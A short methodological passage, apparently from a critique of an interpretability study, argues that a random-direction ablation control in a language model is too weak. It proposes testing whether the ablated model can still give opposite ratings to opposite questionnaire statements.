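The random control doesn't show which explanation is right either. In a model with around 4,000 numbers per activation, twelve random directions contain on average about 0.3% of an activation's squared length, so removing them changes very little. Directions for numbers and ratings probably contain much more, and may be necessary for answering a questionnaire at all. A better check would be whether the ablated, unsteered model still gives opposite ratings to opposite statements, such as being talkative and being quiet. If it rates both the same, the ablation has removed its ability to answer the questionnaire, and the failure of steering is little evidence about risk.
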